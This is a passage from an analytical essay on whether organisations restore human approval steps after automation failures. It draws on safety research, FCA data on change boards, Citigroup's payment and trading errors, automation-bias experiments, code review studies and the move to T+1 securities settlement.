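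Speed is a separate obstacle to restoring an approval step. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge's paper about industrial plants and cockpits, points out that a computer can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. An approval step gives a person time to check by making the computer wait. But once customers and trading partners have set deadlines that assume no waiting, a firm that restores the step will miss them. Securities settlement is an obvious place to look for this problem, because markets have shortened the deadlines there.

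Reviewers also lose the ability to review. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they recall this knowledge less well when they seldom use it. The first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would not have that experience. Similarly, a clerk who has processed thousands of invoices knows what an odd one looks like, but a clerk hired after the bank removed the step may not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. It cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents trusted the agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

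Finally, competition may discourage companies from restoring an approval. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand more control to AI. They add that firms and workers invest less in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, so the skill becomes scarce before the automation arrives. They fear this could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

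This argument is about incentives across whole societies and offers no data on approval steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nearly the opposite. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical summary of their essay, they think controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

Restoring a few approvals is also much easier than restoring all of them. If the bank checks only the riskiest 1 percent of its 20,000 payments, it needs two clerks instead of 143. Skills can recover with practice, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for part of each shift, or else training them on simulators. A rule that binds every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage. The one-way view is therefore fairly convincing about full restoration but is a weak argument against restoring only some approvals.

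### The correction view

On the correction view, organisations remove too many checks because the savings are immediate while the losses come later. Managers, courts or regulators act once a serious failure makes the losses visible.

Public pressure can certainly work fast. In March 2015 a pilot at Germanwings, a Lufthansa subsidiary, apparently locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. Lufthansa's chief executive said a rule requiring two crew members in the cockpit was unnecessary. Days after the crash the airline adopted one anyway, and the European Union said it would advise all EU airlines to do the same, according to Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015). (The second crew member did not have to approve the pilot's actions, so the case is only a relative of an approval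 step.)

Rules made after a crisis may also be hard to remove. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, argues that US legislators pass major financial laws hurriedly after crises, with little information and often with ready-made solutions. Checks and balances then make the laws difficult to revise or repeal, so they accumulate from one crisis to the next. If the same were true of approvals, restored ones would last whether or not they worked. Romano considers the laws' persistence a defect and recommends that they expire unless legislators renew them.

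But her argument applies only to approvals that the law requires. No checks and balances protect an approval step that a company chose to add, and a manager may be able to remove it by changing a setting.

Correction also depends on whether the loss reaches someone who can restore the approval step. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that people still debate whether the developers and users of AI agents should be liable for the harm their agents cause. Even where negligence law applies, its scope is narrow. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares it to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A firm might likewise escape liability for deciding to let an agent act alone.

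Liability can also bring back the wrong kind of approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against adding people to a chain of AI agents merely to absorb the blame, with no real control over the outcome. A firm that did so could report that it had restored human approval, but the approver would catch very few mistakes.

### The cycle view

The cycle view treats both the return of an approval and its later decay as normal. Its best-known account of decay is *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He argued that managers push for lower costs while workers look for ways to save effort, and that these pressures together move an organisation towards the boundary of safe operation.

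Several layers of protection can hide the failure of one, because the others still prevent an accident. For example, an approver might stop reading payments because an automatic limit blocks the large ones. A colleague might later raise the limit, believing that the approver still reads every payment. Each decision seems harmless to the person who makes it, but together they leave the payments unprotected.

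Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people responsible for cargo, passengers, timetables and harbour design had each economised without seeing the whole system. He thought safety campaigns could counteract the drift, but only while they kept up the pressure. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift, which shows that his account is coherent but not that real organisations behave this way.

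There is some evidence that firms' focus on safety fades after a serious error. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's two space shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies. After a serious error, firms focused more on safety and less on other goals such as efficiency and innovation. This effect weakened over time, and the renewed focus on other goals led to new errors. The study concerned firms' general focus on safety, so it does not show that they abandoned particular approval steps.

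The law professor John Coffee sees a similar cycle in financial regulation, which he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), he argues that angry majorities can overcome the financial industry only right after a crisis. When the public loses interest, the industry's smaller and better-organised lobby wins back much of what it lost. For example, after the financial crisis, the US passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under close supervision. Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion.

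Coffee and Romano can both be right, because a law can remain in force while it covers fewer and fewer firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to a requirement that auditors examine companies' internal controls. Regulators later relaxed it for smaller companies, and in 2012 Congress exempted "emerging growth companies". Coffee accepts that the original requirement was too expensive for small firms, so not every retreat is a mistake. He also found no comparable retreat in Europe, where no single party can take control and reverse the rules.

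The cockpit rule followed the cycle too. Europe's aviation safety authority relaxed it in 2016 and let airlines assess the risk themselves, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule*. German airlines dropped it in April 2017. Their industry association said an evaluation had found that the rule did not improve security and created some new risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). The airlines stood to benefit from that conclusion, but if it was right, they dropped the rule because they had learned something, not because they had forgotten the crash.

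The cycle view's main weakness is that it is hard to refute. By Coffee's count, the US laws that followed the 1929 crash lasted about half a century, and Dodd-Frank only a few years before the cuts began. If decay can take anywhere from a few years to fifty, someone who holds this view can always say that a lasting approval has not decayed yet.

### Five possible outcomes

To compare the views, it helps to sort what organisations do after a failure into five outcomes.

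| Outcome | What the organisation does | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Full restoration | Requires a person to approve every action the old step covered | Correction, if it lasts |
| Restoration for a narrow class | Requires approval only for some actions, such as payments to new recipients | Correction, though the one-way view can allow for it |
| Temporary restoration | Restores approval for all or some actions, then removes it or lets it lapse | Cycle |
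| Substitute control | Adds another safeguard, such as a delay, instead of restoring approval | One-way, as far as human approval is concerned |
| No change | Continues as before, perhaps after repairing the particular fault | One-way |

The outcome is hardest to interpret when a failure leads to a substitute control instead of a return to human approval. Someone who cares mainly about safety could count this as evidence that failures get corrected, while someone who cares about human control could count it as evidence that removing people is one-way.

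An approval step restored six months ago may turn out to be temporary, so anyone who calls a restoration lasting should say how long it has lasted. The rule's continued existence doesn't show that requests are still being reviewed, since approvers may have gone back to clicking without looking. An organisation can also combine outcomes, for instance by restoring approval for large payments and adding a delay to the rest.

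### Four conditions that might decide the outcome

Which outcome follows might depend on whether the action can be undone, whether an adversary is involved, how many actions there are, and who bears the loss. A simple calculation shows how these interact. An organisation that cares only about money gains from an approval step when

p × d × L × s > c.

Here p is the probability that an action is bad, d is the share of bad actions the approver catches, and L is the loss from one bad action after any recovery. The organisation bears a share s of that loss, and each approval costs it c, including the cost of delay.

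Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs $20,000, an approver would catch half of them, and the bank bears the whole loss. Approval then saves an average of $1 per payment (0.0001 × 0.5 × $20,000), which does not justify a check that costs $2. But if half of the frauds are among the riskiest 1 percent of payments, one in 200 of those payments is fraudulent, and requiring approval for them saves an average of $50 each. The bank should then restore approval for those payments only.

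L is smaller when the action can be undone. If the bank could recover nearly all the money, even the riskiest payments would not need an approver. Bainbridge similarly distinguished a plant that can shut down cheaply, and so should do so automatically, from an aircraft in flight, which a person or a machine must keep flying.

A thief who knows a payment limit can stay just below it, whether the limit decides which payments need approval or replaces approval altogether. The probability of a bad payment then depends on the control itself. This makes a person who can notice something odd about a payment more valuable, although the thief may try to deceive that person too.

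High volume affects d, because tired reviewers catch less, and it makes restoring approval for every action expensive even when each check is cheap. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval for a small share of actions, provided the organisation can identify which ones need it.

The value of s depends on who bears the loss. If customers bear 95 percent of it, the bank's saving from checking each of the riskiest payments drops from $50 to $2.50, barely more than the cost of the check. The bank then has little reason to check them unless the law makes it refund customers or enough of them leave. Customers who each lose a little are also a scattered group, and according to Coffee, a well-organised industry usually beats such groups.

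Restored approvals should therefore be most common for rare, irreversible actions that attract attackers and whose harm falls on the organisation itself. Substitutes are better suited to frequent, reversible actions with no attacker.

### Why publicised failures mislead

Published failures are a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 firms remove an approval step, 50 of them later have a serious failure, and 10 of those restore the step. If journalists report eight of the 10 restorations but only eight of the other 40 failures, half of the published cases will end in restoration. Yet only 20 percent of the firms that had a failure, and 1 percent of all the firms that removed the step, restored it.

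The opposite bias is also possible, because a firm may quietly restore an approval to avoid admitting that it was wrong to remove it. Firms have other reasons for silence. Ramakrishnan's main objection to relying on liability alone, made in the Yale Journal on Regulation, is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because some types of error may be reported more readily than others.

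Even a thorough investigation can exaggerate the importance of a missing approval. Rasmussen observed that workers routinely break written rules to get their work done, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. An investigator who finds that nobody approved the action that caused the accident may conclude that an approver would have stopped it, without looking at the many unapproved actions that went well.

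The drug company study by Haunschild and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it covered every firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004, whether or not the firm made the news. A similar study of approval steps would need a list of organisations that had removed one, including those where nothing went wrong.

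## How often human approvers catch errors

Whether an approval step is worth keeping depends heavily on the share of bad actions that the approver catches. For a review published in February 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected data from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms on more than a million software changes they made to live systems in 2019.

The firms classed nearly 68,000 of these changes as "major", meaning high-risk or high-impact. Major changes usually need approval from management and a change advisory board. The boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. Yet 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes. The FCA questioned whether boards were an effective safeguard and suggested that many of them act more like "flight control",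 coordinating changes more than inspecting them.

Firms send their riskiest changes to the boards, so the gap between 3.8 and 1.6 percent does not show that the boards failed. People from the firms told the FCA that major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to break into smaller pieces. Nobody knows how often the same changes would have failed without a board.

The approval rate is hard to interpret too, because the FCA's figures are compatible with the boards catching either a tenth of faulty changes or three quarters of them. Suppose firms submit 1,000 major changes and the boards reject 100. At a failure rate of 3.8 percent, about 34 of the 900 approved changes cause incidents. If the boards picked their rejections at random, about four of the rejected changes would have failed, so the boards caught about four of 38 faulty changes, or roughly a tenth. If all 100 would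 have failed, the boards caught 100 of 134, or about three quarters.

A board can also prevent failures without rejecting any changes. A developer who knows the board will ask for a recovery plan may write one in advance or drop a change that is not ready. The board might also ask for improvements before approving a change.

Still, the boards that rejected nothing are hard to defend. The 23 firms averaged almost 3,000 major changes each and about 110 incidents from those changes. A board that reviewed roughly that many changes and rejected none either had exceptionally careful developers or approved changes out of habit.

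Firms rush or shorten the approval process for emergency changes, and about 1.5 percent of these changes caused a new incident, slightly less than for changes in general. This may not show that the full process adds little, because, as the FCA points out, an incident may already have been open for the fault under repair. The FCA also found that firms had fewer incidents when their governance arrangements were more than a year old, or when they drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to assess changes. These are correlations among a small number of firms. To measure what an approval board catches, a firm would have to send similar changes at random either to the board or straight to release, or give the board some changes with known faults.

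### Three mistakes at Citigroup

Three errors at the US bank Citigroup show why people miss things. In August 2020, its subsidiary Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also mistakenly sent them about $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal of a loan that was not due until 2023. A summary of the court case on the legal research site Midpage (2022) attributes this to a data-entry error in the bank's loan software. The principal should have gone to an internal "wash" account.

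The amount would have looked right to anyone who compared it with the loan records, because the transaction was supposed to include the full principal. Only the destination was wrong, so an approver could have caught the mistake by checking where each part of the money would go.

Citibank noticed the mistaken Revlon transfer the next day and recovered about $385 million by asking for it back. Ten asset managers kept the money they had received, and the bank won its claim to about $500 million only on appeal, in September 2022, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022).

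In May 2022 a London trader at another subsidiary, Citigroup Global Markets, wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes what the trader saw next.

The trader checked the order's value, but the data feed that supplied the price had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1. The value field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected, so the trader carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

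A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes. The warning about the basket's total value was useless because the missing price data had left it without a figure. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override every warning that the software allowed, and chose to override. Limits that traders could not override removed $248 billion of the order. A final box gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader got past both boxes in at most about 40 seconds.

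Missing data explains the trader's first misreading but not the last, because the final box showed the correct figure, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader had already checked the value once and may have treated the box as a formality. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which imposed a separate fine of £33.9 million, criticised the warnings because traders could easily click through them.

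Automatic controls then blocked or suspended most of the remaining orders. The trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million. The people responsible for monitoring trades were little help. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake in a different system, which showed the desk's overall exposure as a rapidly growing bet on falling share prices. The trader had expected a bet on rising ones.

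No second person had to approve this order, so the case is about a trader confirming their own work. The changes to trading controls that the FCA lists were all to automatic limits, and none added an approval step. The firm made its software cancel any basket worth more than $4 billion, a type of limit that its New York desk had used since 2013. It also lowered the limit on each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. After a smaller trading loss in 2018, by contrast, the firm told the Prudential Regulation Authority that it would require a senior manager to approve orders with no price limit. The $4 billion limit is almost 70 times the size of the basket the trader intended, so the firm still relies on traders to notice smaller mistakes.

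Citigroup's $81 trillion error of April 2024 was missed by both the employee who entered the payments and a second official assigned to check the entry. A sanctions check had held up four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology staff told the employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. Citigroup credited the account with $81 trillion the next business day. This account comes from The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), which cites an internal account and unnamed sources, since no regulator has published findings on the case.

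The article explains what misled the first employee but not what the second official saw. If the official was looking at the same entry, comparing it with the original instruction for $280 should have exposed the error at once. The official most likely did not make that comparison carefully, or perhaps was not used to how the backup screen displayed amounts. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the mistake 90 minutes after it took effect.

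Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes the bank as saying that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. Citigroup concluded that it should continue replacing manual processes with automated ones. Automation would have prevented the typing error, but a person was the one who noticed it.

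The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. These figures do not show how often the bank's approvers catch errors, because calculating that rate would also require the number of errors they stopped. Banks do not have to report near misses to US regulators, so there are no comprehensive figures for other banks either.

### Approvers who see a suggested answer

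Experiments can measure how often people catch errors, which company records usually cannot, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Many test for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and disregard information that contradicts it. This bias matters when a person has to approve a decision that software recommends.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms after seeing an AI system's suggestions, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises this result alongside an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the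 researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly under either label, so an approver who first sees a colleague's wrong answer may be misled in much the same way.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts, who judged whether more or less than 25 percent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. They made their own estimate first and then saw the AI's. They switched to the AI's side in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The paper reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to more than 7 percent of the wrong advice they saw. Making an estimate first may have protected them somewhat, but the two experiments differ too much to be sure.

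People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with West Point military cadets. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent for the public and 3.9 percent for the cadets, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. An approver who behaved this way would delay many legitimate requests. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the machine fails to flag, which is the more serious danger where software decides which cases a person sees.

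Studies may disagree partly because they recruited different kinds of participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

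This explanation does not fit the mammography experiment well, because its participants were radiologists reading mammograms. Company approvers are also doing their real jobs, but that does not guarantee they have much incentive to be careful. A manager reviewing the fortieth routine invoice of the day may care no more about getting it right than someone paid a few cents per answer.

The effort required to reject a suggestion also affects how many errors people catch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Similarly, an approver who can approve with one click but must explain every refusal has a reason to check less carefully. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes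 to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

### Code review

DORA recommends review by a colleague instead of a board. Whether this is good advice depends partly on how many faults colleagues find. Recent experiments mostly test whether AI helps reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with comments from a language model. The comments changed what the developers focused on, and they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They did not save time or feel more confident. In a separate company study of 4,335 proposed changes, developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and the changes took longer on average to complete.

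AI may be more useful as an additional reviewer because it notices different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments on 179 proposed code changes with the improvements that human reviewers had already suggested. ChatGPT repeated only 10 percent of the human suggestions, but it also raised many issues that the humans had not, and about 40 percent of these were meaningful. For the earlier two-checker calculation, this means that ChatGPT and human reviewers seem to miss few of the same problems. However, someone still has to sort the meaningful comments from the other 60 percent. The study also looked at suggestions for better code, so it does not show what share of faults either reviewer caught.

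Researchers can measure the share of errors people catch by planting faults. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), students tested a program with 38 known defects, 37 of them planted by earlier researchers. The ten best students without AI support found 24 defects between them, compared with 31 for the ten best with it. Seven students without support found none, compared with one student with it. The students were testing software rather than reviewing it, and they could withhold their results, which may have removed some poor performers. A firm could test its approvers the same way by mixing a few false invoices with the real ones, with a safeguard to stop any payment, and counting how many the approvers reject.

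### What makes a check informative

Without such a test, rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without examining them, can be very hard to spot. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect approver who handles 200 requests a month still has about an 82 percent chance of receiving no bad ones and approving them all. In such a month, their record will look identical to that of a colleague who approves everything without reading it.

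An approval is informative to the extent that it lowers the chance that a request is bad. Suppose 1 percent of requests are bad and the approver approves every good one. If the approver also approves 90 percent of the bad ones, an approved request still has a 0.9 percent chance of being bad, so the approval is almost uninformative. If the approver approves only 20 percent of the bad ones, the chance falls to 0.2 percent.

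Approvers need few enough requests to have time to check each one. The bank clerk in the earlier example, who could approve 140 payments a day, would have only 18 seconds for each if there were 1,400. Long lists of warnings and frequent permission requests from AI agents cause the same problem. However, in *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion, although it made their errors larger.

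Information from a separate source seems to matter more. At Citigroup, the employee who caught the $81 trillion credit was looking at account balances, and the trader noticed the $444 billion order on a different system from the one used to enter it. The bank could add a separate source to an approval by having a second clerk type the amount from the customer's original instruction, without seeing the first clerk's entry, and having software compare the two. This would probably have stopped the $81 trillion credit, unless the second clerk also left the 15 zeros in place.

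The approver must also be able to refuse without much trouble. The Citigroup trader could not send back only the suspicious orders, and had to either override the warnings or cancel the entire basket. In an office, refusing may mean an argument with a senior colleague or blame for a missed deadline. The evidence here is thinner, because the FCA did not establish whether the boards that approved everything had no reason to refuse or could not realistically do so. A firm with no refusals on record could start by asking its approvers what they think would happen if they said no.

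## Securities settlement: deadlines that leave no time for manual steps

When an investment fund buys shares, someone acting for the fund normally agrees to the details of the trade before settlement, when the shares and money change hands. Software now does this for some trades, partly because regulators have left people less time. The United States cut the time between a trade and its settlement to one business day, known as T+1 (T is the trade date), on 28 May 2024. The EU plans to do the same on 11 October 2027, in coordination with the UK and Switzerland.

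### The path of a trade

Suppose a manager buys 10,000 shares for three pension funds. A broker carries out the order (execution). The manager tells the broker how many shares go to each fund and into which account (allocation), and the broker sends back the terms of each allocation (confirmation). The investor's side then agrees to those terms (affirmation). The manager can affirm the trade itself or leave that to a custodian, the bank that holds the fund's securities. Hedge funds often leave it to a prime broker, which also lends them money and shares. At settlement, the buyer receives the shares and the seller receives the money.

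Affirmation is an approval step whose main purpose is to catch mistakes. The approver acts for the broker's customer, not for the firm that prepared the confirmation. Market Business News' *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations* lists the account, quantity and place of settlement as details that may not match and can take time to sort out.

Central matching replaces manual approval with an automatic comparison. The manager and the broker each send their own record of the trade to a shared platform. If the records match, the platform affirms the trade, so people deal only with the trades that do not match. This is probably a better check than having a clerk read the broker's figures and click "agree", because the two firms produce their records separately.

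However, a match shows only that both sides recorded the same trade, not that the investor meant to make it. If a manager orders ten times too many shares, both records will contain the wrong number. Matching would not have caught the mistaken sales by a Citigroup trader in London in 2022, because the firm really had sold the shares.

### From five days to one

Trades usually took five business days to settle until the SEC, the US securities regulator, set a three-day standard in 1993. It cut this to two days in 2017 and adopted a one-day standard, T+1, in 2023 (SEC, 2023).

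A longer cycle gives people more time to find mistakes, but it also increases the risk that one side goes bankrupt before it delivers. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, makes its members deposit money to cover this risk. The SEC said it moved to T+1 partly because volatile markets in 2020 and 2021 had highlighted possible weaknesses. It responded to market stress by shortening the wait, unlike managers who add an approval after a software outage.

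Two new SEC rules cover the steps before settlement. Rule 15c6-2 requires brokers to aim, through written agreements or enforced written policies, to complete allocation, confirmation and affirmation "as soon as technologically practicable" and no later than the end of the trade date. The other requires investment advisers to keep records of all three steps, which preserves the evidence that an approval would provide.

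Rule 17Ad-27 requires the central matching platforms to have policies reasonably designed to facilitate straight-through processing. They must also file an annual report on their progress in a machine-readable format.

Both rules allow a person to affirm a trade. Rule 15c6-2 lets firms decide how to meet the deadline. The SEC considered requiring specific outcomes under Rule 17Ad-27, but chose to require policies and reports instead. The buyer and seller can also expressly agree to a later settlement date when they make the trade.

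### Results in the United States

The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), an industry-owned company that clears and settles US share trades, sets the cutoff for affirmations at 9 pm New York time on the trade date. At the end of January 2024, 73 percent of transactions met it. On 29 May, the day after the switch, 94.55 percent did (DTCC, 2024). DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) gives almost the same figure for April 2026, 94.8 percent.

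The rate depends on who affirms the trade:

| Who affirms | Share of eligible volume, April 2026 | Affirmed, end of January 2024 | Affirmed, 29 May 2024 | Affirmed by 9 pm, April 2026 | Affirmed by midnight, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime broker | 60% | 81% | 98.6% | 98% | 99% |
| Automatic match | 11% | 92% | 97.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Custodian or manager | 19% | 51% | 84.3% | 87% | 89% |
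| Custodian only | 10% | Not given separately | Not given separately | 80% | 91% |

Automatic matching was already at 92 percent in January 2024, so it had little room to improve. The largest rise, from 51 to 84.3 percent in four months, came where custodians or managers affirm trades themselves. DTCC does not say how much of this came from staff working faster and how much from firms' own software. Either way, most of these trades met the deadline without central matching.

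Automatic matching also covers only 11 percent of the volume. Prime brokers affirm 60 percent, and DTCC does not report how much of that involves a person. The two groups at the bottom of the table account for 29 percent of the volume but about three quarters of the affirmations that miss the 9 pm cutoff. Many of these are only a little late, since the custodian-only group's affirmation rate rises from 80 percent at the cutoff to 91 percent by midnight.

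Faster settlement could have led to more fails, which are trades that do not settle on the due date. The fail rate at DTCC's clearing house was about 2.0 percent in May 2024, before the switch, and 2.14 percent in April 2026. For other trades at its depository, the rate was 3.01 percent in April 2026. That rate may have risen or fallen slightly since May 2024, because DTCC has published two different figures for that month, 2.83 and 3.24 percent.

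The clearest gain was a drop in the deposits that members keep at the clearing house. According to a review of the switch, summarised by DTCC (2024) that September, these deposits averaged $9.8 billion under T+1, $3.0 billion (23 percent) less than in the previous three months, which freed that money for members. The deposits would have halved if they had depended only on how many days of trades were unsettled.

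DTCC runs a matching platform and helped lead the move to T+1, so it has an interest in reporting success. The fail rate also misses some mistakes, such as when a hurried clerk affirms the wrong quantity and the trade still settles on time. The figures therefore show that people and software met the deadline, but not whether people now check trades less carefully.

### Europe's timetable

The EU T+1 Industry Committee's *EU T+1 Securities Settlement Handbook* (2026) warns firms not to expect a repeat of the American experience. The EU has 27 national markets, 31 depositories and several currencies, while the US has one central depository and one currency. Giovanni Sabatini, who chairs the committee, has stressed the need to "eliminate manual interventions across all stages of the post-trade lifecycle", quoted in EFAMA's *The EU T+1 Industry Committee finalises High-Level Road Map* (2025).

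The handbook sets out the evening and the following day in Central European Time:

| Time | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 17:00, trade date | Investors have asked for the return of any lent shares they need |
| 22:30 | Clearing houses have offset purchases against sales and told members what they owe |
| 23:00 | Investors and brokers have completed allocations and confirmations |
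| 23:59 | Settlement instructions have reached the depositories |
| 00:00, settlement date | Settlement has opened |
| 15:30 | Borrowers have returned the recalled shares |
| 16:00 | Earliest time at which depositories stop settling trades against payment |

Most of these times are industry recommendations, but the 23:00 deadline is law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026) requires professional clients to get their allocations and confirmations to the investment firm by then. The previous rules let them wait until noon on the next business day in some cases. For a trade made at 17:00, this cuts the maximum time from 19 hours to six.

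The 23:59 deadline is less strict. From October 2027, depositories must require instructions by that time of day "where feasible", but a late instruction goes into the next round of settlement. The sender pays a penalty only if the trade itself settles late.

The deadlines for allocations and confirmations depend largely on when the settlement systems start. The UK allows both until 23:59 because settlement there begins at 06:00, whereas EU systems run overnight.

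The EU regulation goes further than the SEC's rules because it also controls how firms communicate. Professional clients must send allocations and confirmations in a machine-readable format, except during a temporary technical failure, which they must document. In May, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, proposed removing oral allocations and confirmations from its guidelines except during such failures. According to PwC Legal, the proposals would also restrict email and on-screen entry to machine-readable formats. The final guidelines and the 23:00 deadline both apply from 7 December 2026 (Legal 500, *Getting Set For T+1*, 2026), ten months before T+1 itself, so that firms have time to test their systems.

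A client that supplies all the details in advance can agree in writing with its investment firm not to send allocations and confirmations. Depositories must also be able to deliver part of an order automatically when the seller has only some of the shares, unless either party opts out.

The regulation replaces phone calls and free-form emails with machine-readable messages, and the deadline makes a human decision harder to fit in. But the regulation still allows a manager to read the terms of a trade and decide whether to agree before the software sends the confirmation.

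Firms that already used automatic matching looked well prepared in 2026. DTCC's *T+1 Readiness Metrics* (2026) reports that in the first quarter, firms on DTCC's platform matched 98.6 percent of trades on the trade date in Germany, 98.1 percent in France and 97.6 percent in the UK, compared with 98.9 percent in the US. The rate in Ireland was lower, at 88.6 percent. These rates exclude firms that do not use the platform, which are likely to find the change hardest.

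Even on the platform, some settlement details do not come from DTCC's database of standing settlement instructions, which record where a client's shares and cash should go. In April 2026 the database supplied these details for 91 percent of managers' allocations in the Americas and 82 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to the handbook, one of the main problems in settlement is that firms often pass these instructions on by hand and in different formats.

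In *DTCC warns Europe’s T+1 shift could expose settlement failures and funding costs*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that DTCC's Val Wotton urged firms in October 2026 to automate faster, test more and prepare for exceptional situations.

### Errors, lent shares and currency

The most general objection to T+1 is that it leaves too little time to correct errors. According to a 2022 industry paper cited by the European Commission, firms might have only two core business hours between the end of trading and the start of settlement.

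This matters most for trades made late in the day. The handbook recommends that firms send instructions continuously, so that staff can correct a morning trade in the afternoon. They can also correct mistakes after settlement opens. If they discover a wrong account number at 09:00 on the settlement date, they still have at least seven hours before the recommended cutoff for trades against payment. That is much less time than under T+2, but enough to fix a simple mistake manually.

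Firms outside Europe find the deadlines harder to meet. In winter, the 23:00 deadline falls at 07:00 the next morning in Tokyo, and a trade made at 17:00 in Europe happens at 01:00 Tokyo time. The handbook acknowledges that such firms may find it impossible to submit settlement instructions by 23:59, and suggests that they make other arrangements with their custodians and counterparties in Europe. A firm in Tokyo could employ night staff, automate the work or let a European custodian do it. The last option keeps a person involved, but the custodian may know less about what the manager intended.

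Funds often lend shares to other investors for a fee, and a fund that sells lent shares must recall them in time to deliver them. Under the handbook, recall requests should be in by 17:00 on the trade date and the shares should be back by 15:30 the next day, half an hour before the earliest cutoff for settlement against payment. A fund that sells lent shares at 17:30 has already missed the first deadline, however good its software is, and may have to rely on the borrower to respond to a late request.

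A foreign buyer may also need to obtain euros before it can pay. CLS, a settlement system for currency trades, completes both sides of each trade together, so that neither party pays and gets nothing in return. Firms must submit a currency trade by midnight for CLS to settle it the next day. A buyer that misses this deadline might still obtain the euros another way but could lose this protection, in which case T+1 would have reduced the risk in the share trade but increased it in the currency trade.

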